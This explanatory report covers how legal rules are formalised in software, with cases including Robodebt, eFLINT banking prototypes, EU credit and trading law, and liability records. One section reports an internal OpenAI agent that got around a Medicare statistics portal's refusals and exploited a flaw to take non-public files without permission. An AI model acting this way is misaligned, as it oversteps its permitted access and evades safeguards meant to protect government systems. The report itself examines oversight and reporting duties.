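France's public finance directorate has used a specialised language called M to calculate income tax since 1990, and the system now serves roughly 40 million tax households. Researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, presented the language Catala in 2021. They have used it to formalise housing benefit and have worked with the directorate on rewriting the income tax calculation. M's scale is not evidence of how well Catala would work across a whole agency.

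Calculation is a good place to start because the same inputs should always produce the same amount. But a correct tax bill can still reach the wrong person or arrive after the legal deadline. The Dutch tax administration, which also paid childcare benefits, had experience with formal tax rules, but this did not protect the families affected by the benefits affair.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to reclaim benefits from people who had supposedly received too much. The department responsible compared the income people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed and a person did not provide other evidence, the department often divided the annual income equally among 26 fortnights and recalculated the benefit for each one.

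The law required the department to use the income for the fortnight in question. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight. She is therefore entitled to the full A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights without work.

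Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 every fortnight. The formula then reduces her benefit by A$450 a fortnight, and the department claims back 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing. The arithmetic is correct, and the program would produce the same debt for anyone with the same figures.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it recorded unlawful claims of at least A$1.76 billion against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to the commission's figures, it cost A$971 million and saved A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

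Explicit rules could have exposed some of the scheme's failures, provided that the department had used them properly:

| Failure | Could explicit rules have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| Averaging had no basis in the law | Yes, if a lawyer had to link every rule to a legal source and approve the link |
| The method produced false debts for people with irregular work | Yes, if someone had tested a case like the woman's |
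| The department treated missing payslips as grounds for averaging | Yes, if fortnightly income had to stay "unknown" until there was evidence |
| The government continued after lawyers had warned against the method | No, because officials already had the warning |
| Demands for money caused fear and distress | No, because a correct calculation does not measure the effect on the person |

The rule at fault would have been short, stating that annual income divided by 26 counts as income in each fortnight. It is a rule of qualification because it treats a tax record as a fact about a particular fortnight. If the department had published the rule, lawyers and claimants' advocates could have challenged it directly instead of trying to infer the method from individual letters.

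A checker would not have found the mistake by itself. If a programmer had entered averaging as the department's interpretation, the software would have reported that every calculation complied with the rules. The logs would have been orderly, and an audit using the same specification would have confirmed the debts. Applying a rule consistently helps people only if the rule is lawful, because automation repeats an unlawful rule's error in every case it handles.

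Lawyers in the social services department warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that heard appeals ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and it conceded the point only in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato. So a lack of information was not the main problem either. Formal rules might have made the lawyers' warning harder to ignore, but someone still needed the authority and willingness to stop the scheme.

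Requiring an official to approve each debt would not have been enough either. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts some fully automated decisions in Europe, but an official's approval does not make an unlawful calculation lawful. An official who could not question the averaging rule, or who deferred to the program, would have approved the same debts.

### An agent outside the agency's system

Australia's next widely reported case after Robodebt involved an outside company's agent rather than software that a government agency controlled. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending obtained non-public files from Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

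Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government released to parliament. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another government institute, then turned to the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. It exploited a weakness in the portal's public interface to retrieve files without a private account.

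According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor and said that contact with three other government sites had involved only public information. However, Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the premier of New South Wales said an agent had accessed a research database at the state's crime statistics office.

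Specifying Services Australia's own rules better would not have stopped the OpenAI agent. The case-management prototype guides officials who log in to it, and a normative advisor informs agents that send it questions and reports. The OpenAI agent did not log in to the former or send questions or reports to the latter. The law may have applied to OpenAI, but the agency's software had no way to turn legal norms into duties for the agent.

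The portal refused some of the agent's requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had found a way around these blocks (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). The agent lacked permission to obtain the files, but a flaw in the portal allowed it to. The agency therefore needs a barrier that stops outside agents whatever rules they follow, and a monitor that detects when the barrier fails.

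Services Australia's monitoring did not detect the access. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, after reviewing past agent runs. The company emailed the agency on 10 September, using an address for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

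In November the government accepted the recommendations of a review of the incident, including mandatory reporting when AI systems behave in unintended ways or cause security incidents. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the government also plans to create a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties. Under the rules at the time, the company could decide whether to disclose an incident.

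This approach puts the duty on the company that controls the agent, as the 2018 proposal for self-driving cars did. OpenAI can check what its agents do before their requests reach a government website, and it can stop a run when something goes wrong. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests. He said this had allowed it to notify New South Wales of another case of improper access within 48 hours.

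A reporting duty still depends on someone noticing the incident and knowing who controls the agent. Services Australia had to rely on OpenAI for both. If the operator had been anonymous or chosen to stay silent, the agency might not have learned of the access.

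## Banking: customer checks, credit and trading

Banks have to check people who may be trying to deceive them. Anti-money-laundering law requires a bank to identify its customers, find out who ultimately owns a company or benefits from a payment, and report unusual transactions. Bankers call the checks on customers "know your customer", or KYC. Several banks may each have information about the same person, but privacy law limits what they can share.

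A prototype that van Binsbergen presented in February 2021 models such checks with software agents, eFLINT rules and automatic enforcement. Its agents are clients, employees, banks in a consortium, a data broker and an enforcer. The broker collects data from the banks and calculates clients' risk, and the enforcer responds when a bank misses a deadline.

The rules come from three sources:

- The sharing agreement binds the banks. Any member may ask the broker to calculate the risk of a client or potential client, and the broker has the power to oblige members to share information about their own clients.
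- The internal policy binds a bank's employees, who have to analyse a client's risk within four weeks of creating or changing the client's profile.
- The GDPR governs the relationship between a bank and its client, including consent and the correction of inaccurate data.

*Towards a DSL for formalising laws and regulations* (Van Binsbergen, 2021) shows each source running as a separate component, much like a normative advisor.

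### From application to risk score

The client in the published run is Sanchez, who works in farming and lives in Chile.

1. Sanchez applies to Bank 2, which tells an employee to interview him.
2. The employee asks for information. Sanchez's program answers only if the employee works for a bank that he has applied to or already uses. It sends his country, line of business and e-mail address.
3. The employee reports that the interview is complete, and the bank accepts Sanchez as a client.
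4. The new profile creates a duty for the employee, under the internal policy, to analyse his risk.
5. The employee runs a risk function and records the result, "LOW".

Bank 1 then asks the broker to calculate Sanchez's risk with an algorithm of its own, labelled "secret" in the diagram. This request creates duties to share his country and line of business. The broker receives both, runs the algorithm and reports the same result.

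The bank accepts Sanchez before anyone has assessed him. European law generally requires a bank to finish its customer checks before the relationship begins, so a real bank would probably need a rule that makes acceptance depend on the analysis.

The employee in the prototype is also a script that records whatever the risk function returns. The function uses only the bank and the client's line of business and country, so at the same bank, a farmer who launders money gets the same score as an honest farmer from the same country. Sanchez also answers truthfully. Mohajeri Parizi points out that people and institutions in such systems may not follow the rules or even have good intentions, so no design can guarantee full compliance.

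If Sanchez tells Bank 2 that he has moved to another country, the software treats his message as a demand to correct his data. Because his profile has changed, the employee also has four weeks to repeat the risk analysis. Until then, Bank 2 may rely on a score based on his old country. Bank 1 has the same problem with its own score. Article 19 of the GDPR requires Bank 2 to report the correction to recipients of the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but the published rules do not model this duty.

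### When a bank sends its data late

In a second scenario, Bank 2 does not send its data in time:

| Event | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Bank 1 checks whether it may request a calculation | It may, because it is a member of the consortium |
| The broker asks Bank 2 for data about the client | The broker uses its power, and Bank 2 has a duty to share |
| The deadline passes | Bank 2 is in violation |
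| Bank 2 receives a demand for the data | The duty continues |
| Bank 2 sends the data | The duty ends |
| The broker sends Bank 1 the result | Bank 2 has no remaining duty |

The agreement's two articles do not specify whether the duty begins with the broker's first request or only with the later demand. If it begins with the demand, Bank 2 was slow but broke no rule. The table assumes that it begins with the first request, because the duties to share in Sanchez's case arose before any delay.

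The only response to the violation is the demand. A bank that ignores every first request loses nothing, so it has little reason to respond on time. The consortium could add a fine, but it would then have to distinguish a careless bank from one whose lawyers consider the request unlawful. Van Binsbergen and colleagues allow for enforcement agents that act on their own or only with a person's approval. A fine should probably need a person's approval.

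Bank 2's lawyers could have good grounds for refusing. The initial check tests only whether Bank 1 belongs to the consortium, and neither run uses the GDPR component. In the first run, Sanchez has applied only to Bank 2, yet Bank 1 obtains his score. The sharing agreement permits this, but a contract between banks cannot remove a client's rights under privacy law.

The prototype shows that agents can follow rules from several sources, and that one bank's act can create a duty for another. Van Binsbergen's stated purpose is to experiment with norms and enforcement methods, for instance by running one scenario under two versions of a rule and comparing the logs. The clients and the risk algorithm are simulated, so a bank cannot use the results to estimate how many money launderers it would catch or how many honest clients it would turn away.

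### Sharing between real banks

Dutch banks and insurers share data about fraud under much stricter conditions. The Dutch privacy regulator gave more than 160 of them permission (DutchNews.nl, 2021). They share details case by case, without a central database, and the regulator can withdraw permission from an organisation that ignores the protocol.

That protocol, the *Protocol Incidentenwaarschuwingssysteem Financiële Instellingen* (2021), names the two foundations that process the data and requires each bank or insurer to sign a contract with them. It also stresses that people need to know which organisation is responsible for their data, so that they can ask questions and exercise their rights. In the prototype, Sanchez exchanges messages only with his bank, so he may not know that Bank 1 has a score for him.

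A-Team Insight's *Dutch Banks to Share Data in Fight Against Financial Crime* describes a plan by five Dutch banks to create an organisation that would monitor all their transactions together. The banks set it up in 2020, but in 2024 they decided to wind down the joint monitoring because a new EU regulation left too little room for it. According to a Delft University of Technology thesis by van Pelt (2026), anti-money-laundering work is still shifting from single banks towards collaboration.

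The Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (2024/1624), which applies from 10 July 2027, allows banks to use automated processes, including AI, in customer checks. But decisions to accept or refuse a customer, or to make the checks stricter or lighter, require meaningful human intervention. An employee who only records an algorithm's output, as in the prototype, would not meet this requirement. The customer can also ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity.

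### Checking the evidence in every file

eFLINT follows events, such as a request or a missed deadline. Hulstijn, in *Evidence-based compliance engineering* (2024), argues that this is not enough for customer checks, because the law concerns the whole set of customers and transactions. A bank may carry out every step in the right order and still have thousands of files without proof of who owns the company.

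His alternative treats compliance as an invariant, a condition that has to remain true whatever changes. It has three parts:

- All cases meet the formal legal requirements.
- Evidence supports the compliance of each case.
- The formal requirements correspond to the relevant legislation.

Suppose a bank has 200,000 business clients and a new law requires proof of ownership for all of them. The change breaks the invariant. A search of the database finds 12,000 files without the proof, and staff contact those clients until every file has it. An event-based system might not flag those clients until they did something new.

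A launderer's forged register extract still satisfies the search, and so does a wrong file uploaded by a clerk. Hulstijn wants to use language software to check whether a document counts as the right type of evidence, but a person would still have to verify suspected cases.

He adds that treating unrecorded facts as false, as eFLINT does by default, is reasonable only where a strict entry procedure ensures complete records.

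Two of his requirements for a bank conflict. The bank has to identify and report all unusual transactions, but it also wants to keep the share of transactions it investigates below a threshold. Suppose it processes 10 million transactions a month and investigates at most 8,000. If its software flags 10,000, the bank has to exceed its limit or leave 2,000 unexamined. The statutory duty should take priority, and a manager who sets the limit needs to know that it can conflict with the law.

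Hulstijn calls the proposal "only a vision" and illustrates it with scenarios from public documents. *A Case Study on Modeling and Validating Financial Regulations* is closer to practice. It concerns the money-market transaction reports that large euro-area banks must send to the authorities. Experts write the reporting rules in Structured English, a restricted form of English, and software translates them into formal logic to check compliance. The study used a subset of the rules for a large European bank.

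Reporting rules are a good fit because they mostly concern whether a report contains the right data in the right form. Deciding whether a transaction is suspicious is much harder. A farmer who deposits €40,000 in cash may be laundering money or may have sold his cattle at a market.

### What banks use today

Van Binsbergen and colleagues list 11 systems, none of which is a banking system, so the customer-check prototype has not led to any known use of eFLINT in a bank. Banks do use explicit rules to flag transactions for investigation, for example when a payment exceeds a certain amount, but those rules do not usually record who owes what duty to whom.

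Hulstijn mentions commercial tools for searching names, analysing data and following changes in the law, and notes that each covers only part of the work. In his view, the companies that failed to report unusual transactions made most of their crucial mistakes when interpreting the legal indicators and matching them to their data, and fewer when carrying out the procedures.

Supervisors can misread the law too. The Dutch central bank objected to how the online bank bunq used new technology in its customer checks. Many of the requirements in Dutch law are open standards, which let banks choose a method. Holland FinTech's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed* (2022) reports that an appeals tribunal allowed the use of new technology. Software that contained only the supervisor's interpretation would have classed a permitted method as a violation.

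After a sharp rise in the number of unusual transactions that banks report, the central bank, DNB, has argued for a more risk-based approach, in which banks spend more time on risky clients and less on the rest. A rule checker can assign the right procedure to each group, but somebody has to decide which clients are risky.

### When a credit score is already a decision

Banks score customers who apply for loans, and a wrong score can keep a person from getting a home or a car. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When the legal basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

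On 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited lenders' ability to argue that a credit score is only advice because an employee makes the final decision. An applicant had been refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the bank a score for the probability of repayment. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal.

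The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would owe the applicant much, because SCHUFA could reply that the bank had made the decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

Responsibility would be harder to assign in the prototype, where Bank 2 supplies the data, Bank 1 supplies the algorithm and the broker runs the calculation. If Bank 1 refused almost everyone with a high risk score, the calculation would probably count as a decision under the ruling. A court would still have to determine which of the three controls it. The sharing agreement could specify in advance who answers Sanchez's questions.

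The ruling also affects what a bank gains by adding a human reviewer. Suppose an employee reviews 1,000 applications with low scores and approves ten. A log can confirm that she opened every file, but the bank still refuses 99% of these applicants. The Court did not set a percentage above which a bank counts as drawing strongly on a score, so a programmer who wrote one into a norm specification would be interpreting the law.

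### What explanation the applicant can demand

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained this right on 27 February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract that cost €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit inadequate.

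The agency has to explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand the explanation, so sending her a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome could be sufficient.

If the agency claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give that part to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

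Suppose a trained model estimates that an applicant has a 12% chance of failing to repay, and the bank refuses everyone above 10%. A rule checker can report that she is over the limit, but not why the model produced 12%. To find out, the bank could rerun the model with altered data and discover that the estimate falls to 9% if she has €2,000 less debt. That helps her, provided that the model would assess her the same way next month.

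Norms can still govern how the bank uses the score:

| Norm | What a program can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An employee reviews every refusal | Whether there is a review on file | Whether she used her own judgement |
| No score may be older than 30 days | The date of the score | Whether the score was right on that date |
| The bank uses the score for credit, not advertising | The stated purpose of each request | Whether the score suits that purpose |
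| The model may not use postcodes | The list of inputs | Whether other inputs reveal where someone lives |
| The bank answers a request for an explanation within a month | The dates of the request and the reply | Whether the explanation fits the model |

A bank could comply with all five norms and still use a model that underestimates the reliability of self-employed people. The third column therefore needs other methods, such as comparing the model's predictions with actual repayments. This comparison is incomplete because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

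From 20 November 2026, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive will give applicants a right to human intervention and a clear explanation when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. The AI Act also classes most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk.

### Trading limits as regimentation

In securities trading, the law already requires firms to make some acts impossible. Article 17 of the EU directive MiFID II covers firms that trade by algorithm. Its detailed rules, in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, require controls that check each order before it reaches an exchange:

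| Control | What the software compares | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | The order's price with a permitted range | An order for the wrong share at a plausible price |
| Maximum value and volume | The size of the order with a limit | A large order in several parts |
| Message limit | The number of messages with a maximum | A few very large orders |
| Limit on repeated execution | How often a strategy has run | One harmful run |

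Each control can catch orders that another misses. An algorithm can get around a €1 million limit per order by splitting a €3 million order into four orders of €750,000, just as the purchasing program split an order for €9,000. The limit on repeated execution can catch this, because it stops the strategy after a set number of runs until a designated member of staff turns it on again. Firms also need limits on their total risk.

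These controls are regimentation, since they stop an order before it leaves the firm. A firm may still submit a blocked order on a temporary basis and in exceptional circumstances, if its risk managers have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. This is close to the locked gate that a person can open.

The controls also have to be hard to dismiss. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but created an order to sell $444 billion worth. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up had listed hundreds of warnings, but the trader could close it without scrolling past the first few lines. In 2024, two British regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

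The EU rules also require a kill function, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue if the limits fail. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Compliance staff must have direct access to the function or constant contact with someone who does, so a person has the authority and the means to stop the algorithms.

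The kill function does not reverse completed trades, so it would not have returned the $1.4 billion worth of shares. It can also leave a firm exposed. Suppose an algorithm has bought shares for €10 million and placed an order to sell futures that would offset a fall in their price. If the kill function cancels that order, the firm still holds the shares but has lost the protection. Whoever uses the function therefore has to know what the firm already owns.

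Limits on single orders also cannot detect market manipulation. A trader may place large orders that he intends to cancel, to mislead others about demand. The pattern of orders and the purpose behind it make this unlawful, so each order can be within every limit. The regulation therefore requires firms to monitor their trading for signs of manipulation, and people have to examine the alerts.

### AI agents that make payments

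Software agents have begun to act for bank customers as well as for banks. In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, Gorelov (2025) describes AI agents that check balances, transfer money and make investment decisions for customers. He is a consultant arguing for new rules, and his article is not evidence of how common such agents are.

The consultancy KPMG recommends treating each agent as an identity separate from the customer. A bank would record who built and operates the agent, what data and tools it uses, what it may do and how to shut it off quickly. The bank would also name one responsible executive. The advice is sensible, but the bank may be unable to check what the agent's operator tells it.

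Supervisors have started to include agents in broader rules on AI. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover agents. Financial institutions would have to keep an inventory of their AI systems and assess the risk of each.

EU payment law already strictly controls some transactions. When a customer approves an online payment with strong authentication, the authentication code has to be specific to the amount and the recipient. If a shopping agent gets approval to pay one shop €120 and then changes the amount to €130, the code no longer works. This protects the customer only because she approves each payment herself.

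An agent that shops while its owner is asleep needs a more general permission. She might allow it to spend €200 a week on groceries until the end of the month, with no more than €80 at any one shop. A bank can enforce these limits before the money leaves her account, and it can add up small payments so that the agent cannot get around a limit by splitting a large payment. She can withdraw the permission at any time.

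But a fraudulent shop could persuade the agent to buy €75 worth of food that never arrives. The payment is within every limit, and the bank may not be able to tell it from an ordinary purchase. A weekly limit would at least cap her loss at €200, so customers should set the limit at an amount they can afford to lose.

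## Records, explanations and liability

If a shopping agent pays for food that never arrives, the bank has a log of the amount and the recipient, but the log does not settle who bears the loss. After a harm, people have to answer four separate questions:

- **What happened?** Sensors, logs and witnesses provide the evidence.
- **Which norm applied?** The answer depends on the rules in force at the time and on how somebody interpreted them.
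- **Who caused the harm?** Investigators compare what happened with what would have happened if someone had acted differently.
- **Who must answer for it?** Law or contract determines this, and may name a party that did nothing wrong.

When a dog bites a postman, the dog causes the injury, but in many countries its owner has to pay even if she broke no rule.

### A record that an outsider can replay

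To check an automated decision, an outsider needs to run it again with the same inputs. This takes at least six items: the version of the rules, the interpretation chosen, the facts and who qualified them, the act, any violation the system reported, and the human approvals.

Suppose a contractor's robot drives into the closed zone 7 of the warehouse at 10:03 and breaks the foot of the technician who is working there. The software that controls entry has kept this record:

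| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule version | Version 14: no robot may enter a closed zone, except to carry an urgent order |
| Interpretation | "Urgent" means that the customer has paid for same-day delivery |
| Facts, and who qualified them | Zone 7 closed since 09:40 (supervisor); order 881 urgent (sales program, from the delivery code); robot 12 at the edge of the zone at 10:03 (the robot's own report) |
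| Act | Robot 12 enters zone 7 with order 881 |
| Violation | None reported |
| Human approvals | The operations manager approved version 14 and its interpretation; nobody approved this entry |

An auditor loads the rules and facts into a rule checker and gets the same result as on the day. She then changes one item at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The checker permits the entry |
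| Order 881 is not for same-day delivery | The checker refuses it |
| "Urgent" means that someone's life or health is at risk | The checker refuses it |
| Version 13, which had no exception | The checker refuses it |

The software therefore applied its rules correctly, and the entry depended on the exception and the manager's interpretation of it. The replay cannot show whether the robot was where it reported to be. The record also doesn't mention the technician, because the rules include no facts about people in the zone.

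The record has to keep the data as it stood at the time, including any errors. If a clerk later overwrites a wrong delivery code with the correct one, the replay will reject the entry, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the software malfunctioned.

Someone could also alter the record on purpose. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes a ledger for multi-agent systems that uses cryptography to make later changes detectable.

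### Making a controller state its grounds

Under the GDPR, the controller must be able to prove that it processes personal data lawfully. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model that requires the controller to state its grounds before anyone uses the data.

The general parts of the law are written once, as eFLINT rules. For each case, the controller's privacy expert adds qualifications, such as the purpose, the legal basis, and whether the purpose is specific enough for people to understand. The system authorises the processing if the rules and qualifications together produce an argument that it is lawful.

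In the paper's example, a company has a contract to deliver goods to Bob, which gives it a legal basis for using his data to print an invoice. It would also like to print a personal offer and put it in the parcel. It has three options, and has to inform Bob about the purpose in each case:

- **Claim that the offer is compatible with the delivery.** The system then authorises the printing, but Bob or the regulator can dispute the claim.
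- **Ask Bob to consent to "marketing".** The system refuses, because the company has not qualified marketing as a sufficiently specific purpose.
- **Ask Bob to consent to "making a personal offer".** If he agrees, the system authorises the printing.

If nobody has assessed whether two purposes are compatible, the system treats them as incompatible. Van Binsbergen and colleagues chose this default for safety. Listing the incompatible purposes instead would be more practical, but if someone forgot to assess a pair, the system would treat it as compatible, which would favour the company.

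The result is only as reliable as the qualifications. A dishonest controller could declare every purpose compatible, or leave people out of the list of those whose data a file contains. The rule on consent requires everyone on that list to have agreed, so an empty list satisfies it automatically. Regulators therefore still need to carry out audits. However, they can dispute a specific claim, and the controller can be required to sign its claims digitally.

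The paper also describes how a Dutch telephone company, KPN, passes tapped calls to the police. Both organisations are controllers under the GDPR, so each must state its own legal ground for processing the data. KPN relies on a legal obligation and the police on their official authority. Each call therefore has two records and two parties to question about it. The case is real, but KPN does not use the system. The model does not yet cover the GDPR's special rules on sensitive data, such as health records.

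### How JustAct settles which rules and events count

Organisations that work together need to agree on which rules apply and what has happened. They could all keep a copy of one shared ledger, but the rules themselves may be confidential. For example, a rule that requires proof of Pam's consent before anyone opens a file on cancer patients reveals that Pam may have cancer.

Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025), in *JustAct*, reduce what everyone has to share. The participants keep a small set of agreements in common. All other rules and facts are statements, which their authors send only to those who need them. Anyone who acts has to name an agreement and attach the statements that justify the act. JustAct permits the act if it meets three conditions:

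1. **Valid:** the agreement and the attached statements, taken together, do not produce an error.
2. **Sourced:** the authors really made all the attached statements.
3. **Based:** the agreement is in force when the agent acts.

In one scenario, Amy, a data scientist, wants to know how many patients St. Antonius hospital has. The hospital states that it controls the patient data, and it runs the count itself. Amy may not read the total yet, because the hospital's control extends to results derived from its data, and she cannot issue an authorisation in its name. The hospital decides that the total is not sensitive and authorises her to read it. She attaches the hospital's statements to her act of reading the total, and any auditor who sees them will reach the same verdict, even if the parties have since replaced the agreement.

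Actors choose which statements to attach, so they can leave out inconvenient ones. In the scenario, a troublemaker called Dan also claims control over the patient data, and everybody ignores him. Amy cannot ignore the hospital's claim, because it is in the same statement that defines the data she needs. If an organisation publishes its data in one statement and its conditions in another, actors may attach only the first.

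JustAct cannot require anyone to act before a deadline, so it could not represent a bank's duty to correct a customer's address without undue delay. It also does not stop a partner from forwarding a confidential statement to an outsider. Esterhuyse and colleagues tested a prototype on recreated scenarios from Brane, a system for processing medical data, but have not yet connected it to Brane.

### From a replay to an explanation

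The eFLINT interpreter used for the lawful-processing model can export the rules, events, facts and results, which is enough for a replay. But neither eFLINT interpreter can yet report how a fact came to be true, which van Binsbergen and colleagues call essential for explanations. An ideal report would list every rule and statement that led to the fact. This is hard because some conclusions depend on the absence of a fact, and because the rules interact with changes that earlier acts made.

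The code for Bob's delivery mistakenly uses two names for the company: "Controller" in the line that claims the legal basis and "Company" in the lines about the contracts. The rules don't connect the two names, so the code as printed would refuse the invoice. A replay would only repeat the refusal, but a report of the missing steps would lead the programmer to the wrong name.

JustAct helps in part, because the people who write an agreement can attach a reason to each error. If Amy tried to read the total too early, the reason attached to the error would be that an authorisation was missing.

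A complete list of steps would still not be an explanation that everyone could use. Van Binsbergen and colleagues expect the technical output of their own model to be too difficult for legal experts in practice. After the accident in zone 7, the people involved would need different things:

| Person | What she or he needs to know |
|---|---|
| Programmer | Which rule and which facts permitted the entry |
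| Technician | The software let the robot in because it treated every same-day order as urgent |
| Judge | Who chose that interpretation and why, whether anyone had warned against it, and whether the evidence is reliable |

The auditor's altered replays help the technician by identifying what would have kept the robot out. The EU Court of Justice suggested giving this kind of information to people who challenge a credit assessment. The judge also needs the manager's reasons for treating late parcels as urgent, which are not in the rules and cannot be recovered by replay. The manager therefore has to write them down when he approves the rule or explain them in court.

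### Measuring who caused what

Researchers have tried to put a number on causal responsibility. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, measure how far one agent's move reduces the options of another:

responsibility = (n₀ − n₁) / n₀

Here n₀ is the number of moves the other agent could have made without a collision if the first agent had followed the norm, and n₁ is the number it could make after the first agent's actual move. A score of 1 means the first agent left the other no safe move, and a negative score means it left the other more safe moves than following the norm would have.

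Suppose two robots are in a narrow aisle with one empty space between them. The robot on the left moves right, the robot on the right moves left, and they collide. The scores depend on what the robots should have done:

| Norm | Left robot's responsibility towards the right one | Right robot's responsibility towards the left one |
|---|---|---|
| Both stand still | (6 − 5) / 6 = 0.17 | (4 − 3) / 4 = 0.25 |
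| Both move one space to the right | 0, because it followed the norm | (5 − 3) / 5 = 0.40 |

Under the first norm, both robots make the same mistake, but the right robot gets the higher score because the left one has less space and so fewer moves to lose. Under the second norm, the left robot bears no responsibility. People must therefore settle which norm applied before using the formula. The formula also covers only a single moment and assumes perfect information, so it gives no score to the person who designed the aisle.

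The scores don't add up to 1, so they are not shares of the blame. Alqithami uses a formula that does produce shares, based on the Shapley value from game theory. Calculating them means checking, for every possible group of agents, whether the event would still have occurred if only that group had influenced what came before. If a collision requires both a route planner and a robot, each gets half. A supervisor who forgot to close the zone gets no share, because adding her to a group doesn't change whether the collision occurs.

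In simulations where 10% of the agents misbehaved, this method ranked the right agent first about 97% of the time. But the software estimates influence partly by testing whether one agent's behaviour helps predict another's, so it can treat a correlation as a cause.

Neither number determines legal liability. A court may find that the supervisor who forgot to close the zone was negligent, although her causal share is zero. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake. If two companies are liable for the same injury, the victim can often claim the full amount from either, so a company with a small share may have to pay everything and then try to recover part of it from the other.

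### Logs under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties take effect in December 2027 or August 2028, along with the Act's other duties for high-risk systems.

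A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority for non-private purposes. A deployer can become a provider, for instance by substantially modifying a high-risk system.

The Act specifies the log's contents in detail only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified the results. For other systems, it does not expressly require the log to record the rule version, the interpretation or the names of those who qualified the facts. A log could therefore comply with Article 12 without containing enough information for a replay.

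### Product liability for software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers are liable for damage from a defect even if they were not careless.

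In the warehouse, several companies might count as the manufacturer of something:

| Party | Possible role |
|---|---|
| Maker of the robot | Manufacturer of the robot, including its built-in software |
| Seller of the entry software | Manufacturer of the software |
| Warehouse company | Normally only a user, but potentially a manufacturer if it developed the software for its own use or substantially modified a product |
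| Contractor that owns the robot | Normally only a user |

If the seller supplied the exception for urgent orders in an update, the technician could argue that the update made the software defective. If the seller still controlled the updates, it could not escape liability just because the original version was safe. If the warehouse company wrote the exception itself, using an ordinary settings screen, the technician's claim against the company would probably depend on national law about negligence or accidents at work.

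A company that sells only a file of norms might argue that it sells information, which the directive does not treat as a product. This argument seems weak if a machine executes the file directly, but courts have not yet ruled on it.

The technician has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If he presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in an understandable form. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A good decision record may therefore help either the technician or the manufacturer.

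An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but the AI Act's minimum retention period for logs is six months. A company could therefore lawfully delete the log long before the technician goes to court.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so someone who wrongly loses a benefit or is refused a loan has to rely on other law, such as the right to compensation under the GDPR.

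### Could an artificial agent be responsible?

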